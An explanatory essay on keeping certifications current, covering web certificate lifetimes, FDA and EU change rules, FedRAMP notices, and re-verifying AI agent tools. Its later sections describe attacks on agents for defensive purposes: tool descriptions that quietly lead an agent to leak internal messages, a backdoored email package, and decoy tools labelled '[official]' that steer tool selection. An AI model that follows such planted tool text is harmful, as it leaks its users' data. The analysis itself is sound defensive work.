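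Even a claim this narrow can go out of date. People who sell a domain or let its registration lapse may still hold a private key and an unexpired certificate for it. They could then impersonate the new owner if they also found a way to redirect visitors. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) found more than 192,000 certificates that servers were still presenting months after the domain had lapsed. In about 7,300 cases, this continued after someone had registered the domain again.

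### From five years to 47 days

Issuers and browser makers set the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. Its first rules let a certificate last 60 months. The Forum later cut this to 39 months, and by 2018 the limit was 825 days. In 2019 it considered a proposal for roughly annual renewal. One argument for the proposal was that some issuers had backdated certificates to escape new rules (CA/Browser Forum, 2019). Issuers voted it down, but the next year Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, and the rest of the industry followed.

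The current schedule comes from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Clint Wilson of Apple proposed. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the only browser makers that voted, all supported it.

| Certificates issued | Maximum validity | Issuer may reuse a domain check for | Longest time from check to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
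| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Under the old rules, an issuer could use a 398-day-old domain check to issue a certificate lasting another 398 days. The certificate could therefore still be valid more than two years after anyone had confirmed who controlled the domain. Shortening only the certificate's validity would have left much of that gap.

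The 47-day limit is based on common renewal practice. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that sites often renew when two thirds of a certificate's life has passed. A 45-day certificate would then need renewal every 30 days, and the other two days give issuers a small margin below the limit.

### The case for the schedule and the doubts about it

Wilson mainly argued that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. Shorter validity periods would also limit the damage from an issuer's mistake and let the whole web replace a broken encryption method sooner. As a side benefit, Wilson expected that sites would have to automate renewal, because nobody wants to do it by hand every month.

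Some members doubted that the last step, a cut from 100 days to 47, was justified. In the email thread *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the Taiwanese issuer TWCA accepted that shorter-lived certificates reduce risk but called this cut too drastic. It warned that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption, because browsers show a small warning for an unencrypted page and a full-page warning for an expired certificate. IdenTrust saw no proven benefit in shortening the validity of certificates that also name the organisation behind a site. A Korean government ministry, whose vote arrived too late to count, expected more work and more interruptions to service.

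Tadahiko Ito of the issuer SECOM had earlier asked which attacks the shorter reuse of domain checks would prevent. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-02-27 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2025), Wilson replied that by the time there was evidence of widespread attacks it would be too late. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it would support almost any limit. There is a strong case for moving away from 398 days, but choosing 47 days over 100 is mostly a matter of judgement.

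### Why browsers rely on expiry more than revocation

An issuer can revoke a certificate early if a domain changes hands, but browsers have struggled to find out about revocations. They can download lists of revoked certificates, but *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes these as too large for browsers to fetch routinely. They can also check each certificate with the issuer's server, but this slows down pages and lets the issuer see which sites people visit. If that server doesn't answer, most browsers connect anyway, so an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the check and still use a revoked certificate.

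Somebody also has to tell the issuer when the facts in a certificate change, and domain registries have no system for doing so. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that issuers had revoked only 4.3% of the outdated certificates in their study. Expiry avoids both problems because the browser only has to compare the certificate's expiry date with its own clock.

The same researchers compared the web with other systems that rely on domain ownership. In Maven Central, a library of Java software components, a developer proves control of a domain once and can then publish under that name indefinitely. About 15% of these names belonged to developers who no longer owned the domain. Ownership had also lapsed for 24% of the links in a system that permanently records which cryptocurrency wallet belongs to a domain, compared with 2.7% of web certificates. A newer version of the wallet system checks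 the domain every time someone uses the link, so it leaves no outdated links.

The web figure covers only newly created domains, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of expiry, but the difference is large. On Maven Central, which lacks this expiry, someone who buys a lapsed domain can gain the right to publish updates to software that other developers already trust. The researchers found 214 names with new releases after the domain was re-registered, though they didn't establish that these releases were malicious.

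### How ACME renews a certificate

Monthly renewal is practical only because of ACME, a protocol that lets a program on the web server obtain certificates without human help. The program asks an issuer for a certificate for example.com, and the issuer replies with a random code. The program publishes a response based on that code at an agreed address on the site, or in the domain's public settings. The issuer checks for the response from several places on the internet, so an attacker who has misdirected traffic in one place can't easily fool it. If the response is right, the issuer signs a certificate and the program installs it. The process usually takes seconds, and the issuer Let's Encrypt charges nothing for the certificate.

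An extension to ACME lets the issuer tell these programs to renew early. Let's Encrypt (2026) rehearses this every year by pretending it has to revoke a large batch of test certificates and sending the signal to replace them. The drill tests something that most of the schemes described so far lack, a quick way for the certifier to reach everyone who holds an affected certificate.

Many sites still don't use automatic renewal. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that about 37% of sampled certificates in EU countries were long-term, and suggested that older systems and large organisations account for many of them.

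### Public logs of every certificate

More frequent checks don't help if an issuer gives a certificate for example.com to the wrong person. Certificate Transparency is meant to expose such mistakes. Issuers submit new certificates to public logs that allow additions but no deletions, and each log returns a signed receipt. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without enough receipts. The owner of example.com can watch the logs and complain about any certificate it didn't request.

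The logs depend on someone watching them, and they don't stop a wrong certificate from working in the meantime. They have also caused failures. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain date range, and SSLMate's *GoDaddy issues thousands of broken certificates* describes how GoDaddy, a large issuer, sent certificates to logs that didn't cover their expiry dates. SSLMate blames such errors partly on people copying the dates by hand, which Chrome's newer rules should make unnecessary.

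### The first year of shorter certificates

It is too early to measure the effect of the 2026 step. DigiCert's *End of 397 day public TLS SSL certificates* says the company began issuing 199-day certificates on 24 February 2026, so the first of these expired in September. Sites that renewed just before the change do not need to renew again until spring 2027.

Outages have already been reported, but there is no good count of them. On 30 November 2026, users of the forum Hacker News discussed a claim that British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi had failed because a certificate had expired. *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026), published by 12happy, a company that sells website monitoring, notes that the cause is unknown. One user had found a replacement certificate dated 25 October and suspected that the server had never loaded it. This is a common fault with automated renewal. The renewal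 program reports success, but visitors still receive the old certificate.

Frequent renewal creates more chances for such faults. Suppose a company renews 1,000 certificates by hand once a year and makes a mistake with 1% of them, causing ten outages. If it renews them every 30 days, it performs about 12,000 renewals a year and must keep the failure rate below 0.08% to have fewer outages. It also has less time to fix each failure. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, calculates that a site has about two weeks to repair a failed renewal of a 47-day certificate. Browser makers plan to limit the next type of certificate, designed to resist quantum computers, to seven days, which would leave about three days for repairs.

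The best-documented disruption of 2026 came from revocation. In October an outsider noticed that some policy details in GoDaddy's certificates didn't match its published rules. GoDaddy corrected the rules but still had to revoke the affected certificates within five days. In its incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, *GoDaddy*, the company counted 404,607 affected certificates and said it had revoked 170,566 of them (42%) by the deadline. Antipov reports that none was still valid by 22 October (*403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, 2026). Some of the certificates belonged to government websites in Gibraltar, whose visitors could see security warnings or lose access.

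The mismatch was unrelated to who controlled the domains. Another issuer, SSL.com, revoked certificates in April over a fault in how it carried out domain checks, although *Compliance Update* (2026) reports no sign that any check gave the wrong result. A longer revocation deadline for errors that don't affect the certified claim would spare users some trouble. But issuers shouldn't decide for themselves which errors matter, because their customers pay them and dislike revocations.

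### What would work for software and agents

Websites can renew their certificates often because checking who controls a domain is quick and easy. AIUC-1 certification can take eight weeks, so a 47-day certificate could expire before the tests for the next one were finished. Even thousands of tests also can't establish that an agent is safe in the way that a domain check establishes control of a domain.

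Although the industry is committed to fast rechecking, the Forum's schedule allows about a year between checks that take more work. By 2029 issuers will have to repeat domain checks after ten days, but they may reuse their checks of an organisation's identity, which can involve documents and staff, for 398 days.

Automatic renewal could still work for the simpler claims about an agent. A program can confirm every day that the tool definitions match their approved content hashes or that the payment system still rejects a refund of €101. If the confirmations stop, the approval should lapse without anyone having to revoke it. But a certificate that combines daily checks with yearly safety tests needs to show when each was last done. Otherwise, automatic renewal could make old test results look new, much as a new website certificate could once rely on a domain check from the year before.

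Public logs would be easy to adopt for AI agents, and a list of certified versions and withdrawn approvals would have helped customers in several of the earlier cases. Domain owners have good reason to look for false certificates in their own names. But an agent's developer has little reason to challenge a certificate that makes its product look better than it is, so researchers, customers or competitors would have to check the logs.

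Enforcement is the hardest part to reproduce. Websites pay their issuers, just as companies pay their SOC 2 auditors, but browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust after repeated compliance failures. No one has comparable power over SOC 2 auditors. The makers of agent clients could gain such power by having their clients refuse to call tools whose approvals had expired. But users whose tools suddenly stopped working might turn the check off, a problem TWCA raised about websites.

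## Approvals that state in advance which changes they cover

A website certificate expires on a fixed date, whether or not the site has changed. Other approvals cover certain kinds of change in advance and require a new review for any other change that could affect the certified claim. This lets developers release improvements and repairs sooner, but developers are usually the ones who decide which kind each change is.

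### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including AI software that reads scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change to a device. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a set of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new authorisation.

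A plan has three parts, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES. The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer may change, such as retraining the software on images from another make of scanner. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, and what results the change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

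Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer decides whether each update falls within it, runs the agreed tests and releases the update if it passes. A manufacturer that wrongly treats a change as covered is selling a version FDA hasn't authorised, and FDA can take enforcement action. But FDA may not notice for some time, because the plan is meant to avoid a submission for each update.

Fibresolve, an AI program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through this process. FDA authorised version 1, which analyses only CT scans, in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the program uses version 1 instead. Some of the researchers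 work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the targets set for the original device. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, after allowing for chance. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
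| Patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better than version 1 is weak. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients and, judging by the published figures, version 2 was right on eight of them. If each version were equally likely to be right, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The 10-point margin is also wide for a program that finds only 41% of cases. By a rough calculation, a version that missed four more of the 83 patients might still have passed.

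For this first update, the previous version was also the one FDA had authorised. A later update could be compared with either. If each update were compared only with the one before, five updates that were each 3 points worse might all pass, and the program would lose 15 points overall. Comparing every update with the authorised version would prevent this. Reusing the same 300 patients is also a problem, because a company that tries enough candidate updates on them will eventually find one that passes by luck. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not an independent validation.

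*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had predetermined change control plans, and 15 of those 28 were for radiology. Uptake may have risen since, because FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December 2024 and issued another version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The count doesn't show how many updates manufacturers have made under their plans.

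A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of plans to add the same mechanism to EU medical-device law, warns that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. They can foresee retraining a model on more scans, but they are unlikely to foresee switching to a type of model that hasn't been invented yet.

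### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. As Nannini and colleagues explain, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

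Under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't need a new assessment. This resembles an FDA plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. One provider might commit to retraining its recruitment system every quarter and releasing the result only if error rates for men and women stay within 2 percentage points of each other. Another might write that it will "retrain as necessary to maintain accuracy", which could cover almost any change.

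The provider decides whether a change is substantial. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products such as medical devices, it also carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve its list of planned changes. If the provider classifies a change wrongly, its system lacks a valid assessment, and national authorities can make the provider correct or withdraw the system. But they have to discover the error first, and the evidence is mostly in the provider's own files.

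In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, so older timetables for the Act may be out of date. Most of the technical standards meant to give providers practical tests were still drafts in early 2026 and were planned to be finished by the end of the year.

### When an agent changes gradually

Nannini and colleagues argue that this test works poorly for AI agents. They distinguish three kinds of behaviour change. An agent that chooses among documented tools or looks up documents is doing what the provider assessed. An agent whose model keeps learning from its users may have undergone a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for that learning. The hardest case is drift that nobody designed, such as when stored memories slowly alter an agent's decisions or the agent finds new ways to combine its tools.

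Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and over a year these notes lead it to reject more people with career breaks. Because nobody released an update, the provider never had an obvious reason to ask whether the system had changed substantially. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't currently sell high-risk agents lawfully in the EU unless they can trace this kind of drift.

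The legal definition doesn't require a change to be sudden or deliberate, so gradual drift could qualify once it affected compliance. Such drift is hard to notice. Nannini and colleagues recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies. They also recommend monitoring that compares the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline and prompts a reassessment when the difference exceeds a set threshold.

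The fixed baseline is the most important part of this advice. If the agent's rejection rate rises by half a percentage point a month, no single month looks unusual, but after a year the rate is six points higher. Small samples would still be inconclusive. If the rate rose from 40% to 46% between two samples of 400 decisions, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The applicants might also have changed, but a provider could avoid this problem by giving the live agent the same set of invented applications every month.

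### The Cyber Resilience Act and AI-driven attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from cameras to operating systems. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks before selling it, then handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a declared support period. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, sending a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

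This Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Its introductory text generally exempts security updates that reduce risk and don't change the product's intended purpose, so most manufacturers can patch without the delays of Common Criteria. The manufacturer again decides which updates qualify, and for most products it also does the original assessment. Authorities can order a correction or recall if the manufacturer gets either wrong.

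*Certifying Ghosts* argues that AI-driven attacks make such a dated assessment obsolete. The Act, on this account, rests on four unstated assumptions:

- finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human effort;
- a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of assessment;
- exploitation is rare enough to notice;
- repairs keep pace with discoveries.

AI agents weaken the first assumption by finding many flaws with little effort. The Act can still work in that case because it allows manufacturers to address the most serious flaws first. Losing the other three assumptions is more damaging because a product can become easy to attack soon after its assessment without changing, and the Act requires a new assessment only when the product changes.

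Finding software flaws has become cheap. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at about $152 per task. Models have improved considerably since then.

In an analysis of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most of that fall came before AI agents could attack software well, so they can't be its main cause. The figures exclude flaws that nobody exploited. And if the analysis grouped flaws by year of disclosure, the recent medians are too low, because slower attacks on the newest flaws haven't happened yet.

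The argument also applies to only some of an assessor's findings. If an assessor finds that a camera has no shared default password and accepts only signed updates, a better attacking agent doesn't make those findings false. The claim about known vulnerabilities does go out of date quickly, but the Act doesn't rely on it alone, because the manufacturer must keep repairing flaws after the sale.

As a remedy, *Certifying Ghosts* proposes certifying that AI agents are constantly testing and defending a product. In its tests, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against a defended one. For a robotic lawnmower, the figures were 75% and 8%. These results come from the author's own company, Alias Robotics, and the tests didn't compare the AI defence with patching the robots promptly. The robots are also poor examples of certifications going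 out of date, because a competent first assessment should have caught their flaws. The humanoid had the same built-in encryption keys as every other robot in its fleet, and the lawnmower had a service that required no login.

The same paper also makes a more modest proposal that is easier to support. Regulators would publish a description of what attackers can currently do, update it periodically, and reopen assessments when it changed materially. The EU's Common Criteria scheme already allows reassessment when threats change. Someone would still have to define "materially", but manufacturers would no longer each set their own definition.

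### Requalifying aviation tools

Aviation presumes the opposite, that an approval lapses after a change unless the company can show otherwise. DO-330 is a standard for the tools engineers use to build and check aircraft software. For example, a tool might check that tests have exercised every line of flight-control code. An error in the tool could hide untested code, so engineers who rely on it instead of checking by hand must first qualify it by showing that it does this job correctly.

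Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises when a company that wants to reuse a qualified tool must qualify it again.

| What has changed | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No requalification |
| Only the environment in which the tool runs | Show that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Analyse the impact and requalify the affected parts |

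A changed tool keeps its old qualification only if the company can show that the change doesn't affect the link between the tool's outputs and the certification that relies on them. A complete redesign of the menus may not matter, but a one-character correction to how the tool counts lines may matter a great deal. If the company's argument later turns out to be wrong, its earlier results may be worthless as evidence, and it may have to repeat the checks.

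Zietsman proposes a similar presumption for the documents that govern AI agents, such as system prompts. Each document would list the events that end its validity, and someone would have to revalidate it when one occurred. This is a sensible default, but DO-330's question is much harder to answer for an agent than for a line counter, which always gives the same output for the same input. A new model could affect almost any of an agent's outputs, so an impact analysis might not reduce the retesting much. Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods don't work for AI systems themselves, so the proposal covers only the documents.

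### FedRAMP replaces permission with notice

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has moved towards trusting the provider. It used to require permission for significant changes, and FedRAMP (2025) quoted a complaint that a request often took 4 to 12 months. Some providers kept separate versions of their services for government customers partly for this reason. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could give notice of such changes instead of requesting permission.

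The rules released in June, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes into four types.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules | Nothing beyond keeping a record |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
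| Transformative | Training an AI model on government data | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then after finishing and after checking |
| Change of certification class | Moving to a higher class | Get a new assessment |

The provider decides which type a change is. Its notice must explain that choice and analyze the effect on security or the business. For transformative changes, FedRAMP recommends but doesn't require a review by an outside assessor where human judgement is needed. In an emergency, the provider can make any change first and supply the paperwork afterwards.

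If a provider labels a transformative change as adaptive, its customers lose six weeks' warning and may not hear of the change until two weeks after it is complete. If the provider labels it routine, they receive no notice at all. FedRAMP can ask for the provider's records, and can make a provider under a corrective plan seek approval in advance again, but it needs some reason to look. Even a change correctly labeled routine can carry a serious risk. Routine changes include updates to the signatures that security software uses to detect attacks, and the CrowdStrike file that crashed Windows computers in 2024 was an update of much the same kind.

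### Automated checks and FedRAMP's results so far

FedRAMP has also created a certification path called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. Providers must meet a set of Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes such as making changes by redeploying version-controlled files instead of editing live systems. For Class C, the second most demanding of four classes, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. For a firewall, one check might confirm that the blocking rules are in place and another that it actually blocks traffic.

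Applicants for Class C must have checked their evidence within the previous seven days, and an outside assessor must have examined the service within the previous three months. If the last assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor can review only the update delta, meaning what has changed since then.

Automation hasn't replaced the annual assessment, which FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires for Classes B to D. Assessors must examine the security measures directly instead of relying on documents or screenshots. Providers also submit quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

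The results so far mostly concern speed. A pilot that ended in March 2026 drew 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP had approved the first group and six more providers by 27 April, according to its Phase 2 recap (2026). *Files.com Is Now FedRAMP Certified* (2026) reports that the company received a Class A certification 23 days after applications opened in August. Class A certification can be based on an existing certification under another framework, so its speed is a poor guide to how long the other classes take. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification only on 2 November, according to its changelog (2026).

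There is no comparable evidence yet on security. Assessors in the pilot were unsure how deeply to test, which makes it hard to compare one approval with another. Services that already hold a certification don't have to follow the new change rules until 2027, so few customers can know yet how well providers classify their changes.

FedRAMP's public marketplace now shows customers each service's certification history, whether the provider is under a corrective plan, and whether the certification is a pilot or a full one.

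### Should developers judge their own updates?

There is a strong case for letting developers release repairs before getting permission. Take the earlier model, in which each weekly release has a 1% chance of breaking the certified property, and suppose the developer notices every break at once. If each repair had to wait four months for permission while other releases continued, the software would be out of compliance about 15% of the time. If the developer instead released repairs immediately, but 5% of them broke something else that nobody noticed until a yearly audit, the software would be out of compliance only a little over 1% of the time. The 5% figure is roughly the stricter failure rate in the earlier study of AI-repaired infrastructure code.

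This calculation assumes an honest developer who is trying to fix a fault. Delaying a new feature harms users less than delaying a fix, because the feature doesn't end an existing breach, so it is harder to justify letting the developer approve it. Even developers acting in good faith save time and money by choosing the lighter category. An FDA plan limits this by setting the tests before the developer knows how the update will perform. FedRAMP's rules allow far more kinds of change, but leave more to the provider's judgement.

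Outside reviewers could check a sample of the changes that developers classed as routine. Suppose a provider makes 200 changes a year, ten of which need closer review, and wrongly labels two of those ten as routine. A reviewer who picked 20 of the 192 supposedly routine changes at random would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. Reviewers would probably find more mislabelled changes if they chose ones that affect permissions or the flow of data. FedRAMP already requires providers to keep the records needed for this check. Publishing the results would give the first real measure of how often developers misjudge their own changes.

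## What continuous re-verification would look like for agents and tools

To find out whether a developer has labelled an update correctly, somebody has to compare it with an earlier version. For agents and their tools, software could make that comparison every time and use the result to decide what the agent may do next. The process would have eight steps:

1. Record exactly what the reviewer approved and what it depends on.
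2. Detect every change.
3. Sort each change by what it could affect.
4. Run the tests that fit the change.
5. Send risky changes to a person.
6. Issue a result that expires soon.
7. Have the agent's software refuse or restrict any tool without a current result.
8. Withdraw results that prove wrong and tell everyone who relies on them.

Suppose a company's agents use an email tool made by a small outside firm. A reviewer has approved version 1.0, which can send messages and connects only to the company's mail service. Over the next few months, version 1.1 changes the tool's description, version 1.2 connects to an extra server, and version 1.3 requests permission to read the inbox.

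### Recording what the reviewer approved

The record for version 1.0 would hold content hashes of the program, its tool definitions and its settings. It would also list the tool's permissions, the servers it may contact and the exact version of every component in the program.

Everyone must compute the hashes in the same way. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that evaluates the descriptions of servers in the official MCP registry. An initial check found 781 verdicts that seemed to concern outdated text, but in 34 of these cases the text differed only in whitespace that the scanner had removed before hashing.

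A signed build record connects the program to its source code. The service that builds the program signs a statement of the program's hash, the source version and the steps it followed. The package registry npm already supports such records. A client can then reject a program built from any source other than the one specified. But the record doesn't show that the source is harmless or that the right company wrote it. Whoever published the counterfeit Postmark package could have supplied an accurate record pointing to their own copy of the code.

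An attacker might also break into the build service. Reproducible builds guard against this, because several parties build the program separately from the same source and check that they all get the same hash. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has spent years removing the timestamps and other small variations that make the hashes differ. When the hashes match, a reviewer who has read the source can be fairly confident that the program came from it. Comparing hashes won't catch a malicious line that the reviewer overlooked in the source, because every party's build will include it.

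Tool definitions need similar protection, since the agent acts on them. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each definition, give it a version number and declare the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature, then compares the version and content hash with those the user approved. The user must approve the definition again if the version is newer or if the text has changed under the same version number. If the server offers a version older than the approved one, the client can allow it, warn the user or block it.

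ETDI would have made clients ask for approval again when the Deadbugz server rewrote its descriptions. It offers less protection against changes to a tool's code. A provider can include a hash of the tool's interface, which sets out what the service accepts and returns, but an email tool can start copying messages to a stranger without changing its interface. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider can leave it unchanged.

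### How much change there is to detect

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the whole official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Most worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but clients that had already installed the servers got no warning, and nobody can tell from the registry whether the owner moved a server or an attacker took it over.

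The registry's records contain no tool definitions, so these figures leave out the changes that affect agents most directly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked the tools themselves and found that 54.6% of the tools in servers' initial versions had changed or disappeared by the latest version. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. A system of approvals would also have to handle tools that stop responding.

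Some servers' registry entries change far more often than others. Bharti tracked the registry for 89 days and found that, among servers observed often enough to judge, three quarters had entries that never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If those changes had been spread randomly across servers, 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days, but only 11.9% did. A model that gives every tool the same rate of change, like the one in the first section, therefore overestimates how quickly most approvals go out of date.

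New servers change the most. In a group of servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate of change fell by about two thirds between the first week and the tenth, so a company could save some work by waiting a few weeks before reviewing a new tool.

Comparing hashes takes very little computation, so a program can fetch every description daily and re-examine only those whose hashes have changed. For the registry's 19,000 or so entries, that came to about 39 descriptions a day. Re-examining everything once a week would mean about 2,700 a day. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes, and checking the whole registry less often as a backstop. These counts cover the registry's summaries of each server, which are limited to 100 characters, not the longer tool descriptions that agents receive.

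A company can make these comparisons at a gateway, a program through which all its agents' traffic to remote tools passes. trackr.live points out that traffic to a tool running on a developer's laptop never crosses the gateway. The client has to check those tools itself.

### Remote code that nobody outside can hash

If the email tool runs on its maker's computers, the company can hash the definitions it receives but not the program. Remote attestation can partly fill this gap. The company sends the remote machine a random number. A protected part of the machine's processor hashes the software the machine has loaded, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that the processor's maker vouches for. The company checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. The random number stops the tool's maker from replaying an old answer.

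Together with a reproducible build, this would let a client confirm that a remote machine is running reviewed source code. Large cloud companies already rent out the necessary hardware. Brundage and colleagues mention trials in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used similar hardware for confidential evaluations, though only on small systems outside normal service.

Attestation can't establish that the code is safe. An approved program might also pass its data to a second, unattested machine, so the reviewer has to check where the program sends data. And researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the kind of hardware used for attestation.

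Without attestation, the client can still test how the tool behaves. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's responses to a set of valid inputs when the tool is approved. Before later use, the client secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, the client declines to use the tool.

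The researchers repeatedly ran 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven began giving different responses even though their versions were pinned. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. Reinstalling may have brought in newer copies of the components these tools depend on, so the approval record should list those components.

The check works only if the test inputs reach the changed part of the tool. If an update alters the answers to 5% of inputs, 64 random test inputs will miss it about 4% of the time. If it alters 1%, they will miss it about half the time. In a trial with an agent, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The agent completed as many tasks with the check as without it, so a company that tracked only completion rates would not have noticed the harm.

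Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect data theft that leaves the tool's responses unchanged. That includes the Postmark backdoor, because the agent still received the usual confirmation. For an email tool, the company should also check what was delivered, by sending messages from a test account and looking at the mail service's own list of recipients.

### Sorting and testing the changes

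After finding a change, the software can classify it by comparing the new version with the approved one, without relying on the developer's label. mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?* describes how that small program does this for tool definitions. It assigns different severities to a new tool, a change in the server's identity and a tool that starts accepting a wider range of inputs. Any difference from the approved definitions blocks the new version until a person reviews it. The program doesn't determine whether a change is malicious, and it can't detect what a tool does when an agent calls it.

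A fuller system would apply different tests to each of the email tool's updates.

| Update | Matching test | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 changes the description | Give the agent the same tasks with the old and new text | Approve it if the agent acts the same way; otherwise send it to a person |
| 1.2 contacts a new server | Run it in isolation and record what it sends | Let it run with the new connection blocked until someone has read the code |
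| 1.3 asks to read the inbox | Test whether messages can leak to outsiders | Keep using 1.2 until a reviewer and the inbox's owner agree |

Suppose the program is unchanged in version 1.1, but its new description includes the harmless-sounding advice to include earlier messages "for context". When a tester asks the agent to send a supplier a one-line reply, it now attaches an internal discussion about prices. A person has to decide whether that is acceptable.

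The maker says version 1.2 contacts the new server to report crashes. Running the tool in isolation may confirm this, but code can wait for a date or an instruction before it does something different. Blocking the connection is safer because it doesn't depend on predicting what the code will do. If the tool runs on the maker's computers, however, the company can't see or block the connections it makes from there.

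Re-verification should compare version 1.3 with version 1.0 as well as with 1.2. A tool that could once only send messages could now read the inbox and contact an outside server, even though each update added only one capability.

Adding a tool can also affect an agent whose other tools haven't changed. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested agents that choose from a large pool of tools. A search program picks the ten tools whose descriptions best match the user's request, and a language model chooses one of them. With an ordinary pool of 300 tools, one model chose a suitable tool 77% of the time. The researchers then added misleading tools over ten rounds, some with labels such as "[official]", and adapted them to the model's previous choice. They calculated with 95% confidence that the model had at most a 20% chance of choosing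 a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

Repeating this test after every change to the pool would be wasteful, so Yeon and colleagues propose a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the search program runs on a fixed set of requests before and after the change. For each request, the auditor computes the Jaccard distance between the old and new lists of ten tools:

distance = 1 − (tools in both lists) / (tools in either list)

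If one of the ten tools has been replaced, the lists share nine of eleven distinct tools, so the distance is 2/11, or about 0.18. The auditor also counts the requests whose correct tool has dropped off the list. The full test runs only if the drift exceeds a chosen threshold.

Some evidence supports skipping the full test when a pool gains only harmless tools. When the researchers added 1,000 ordinary tools to a pool of 300, the upper limit on the chance of choosing a suitable tool fell only from 19% to 17% in one test and from 22% to 19% in another. But these results come from the full test, so they don't show how many dangerous changes the screen would miss.

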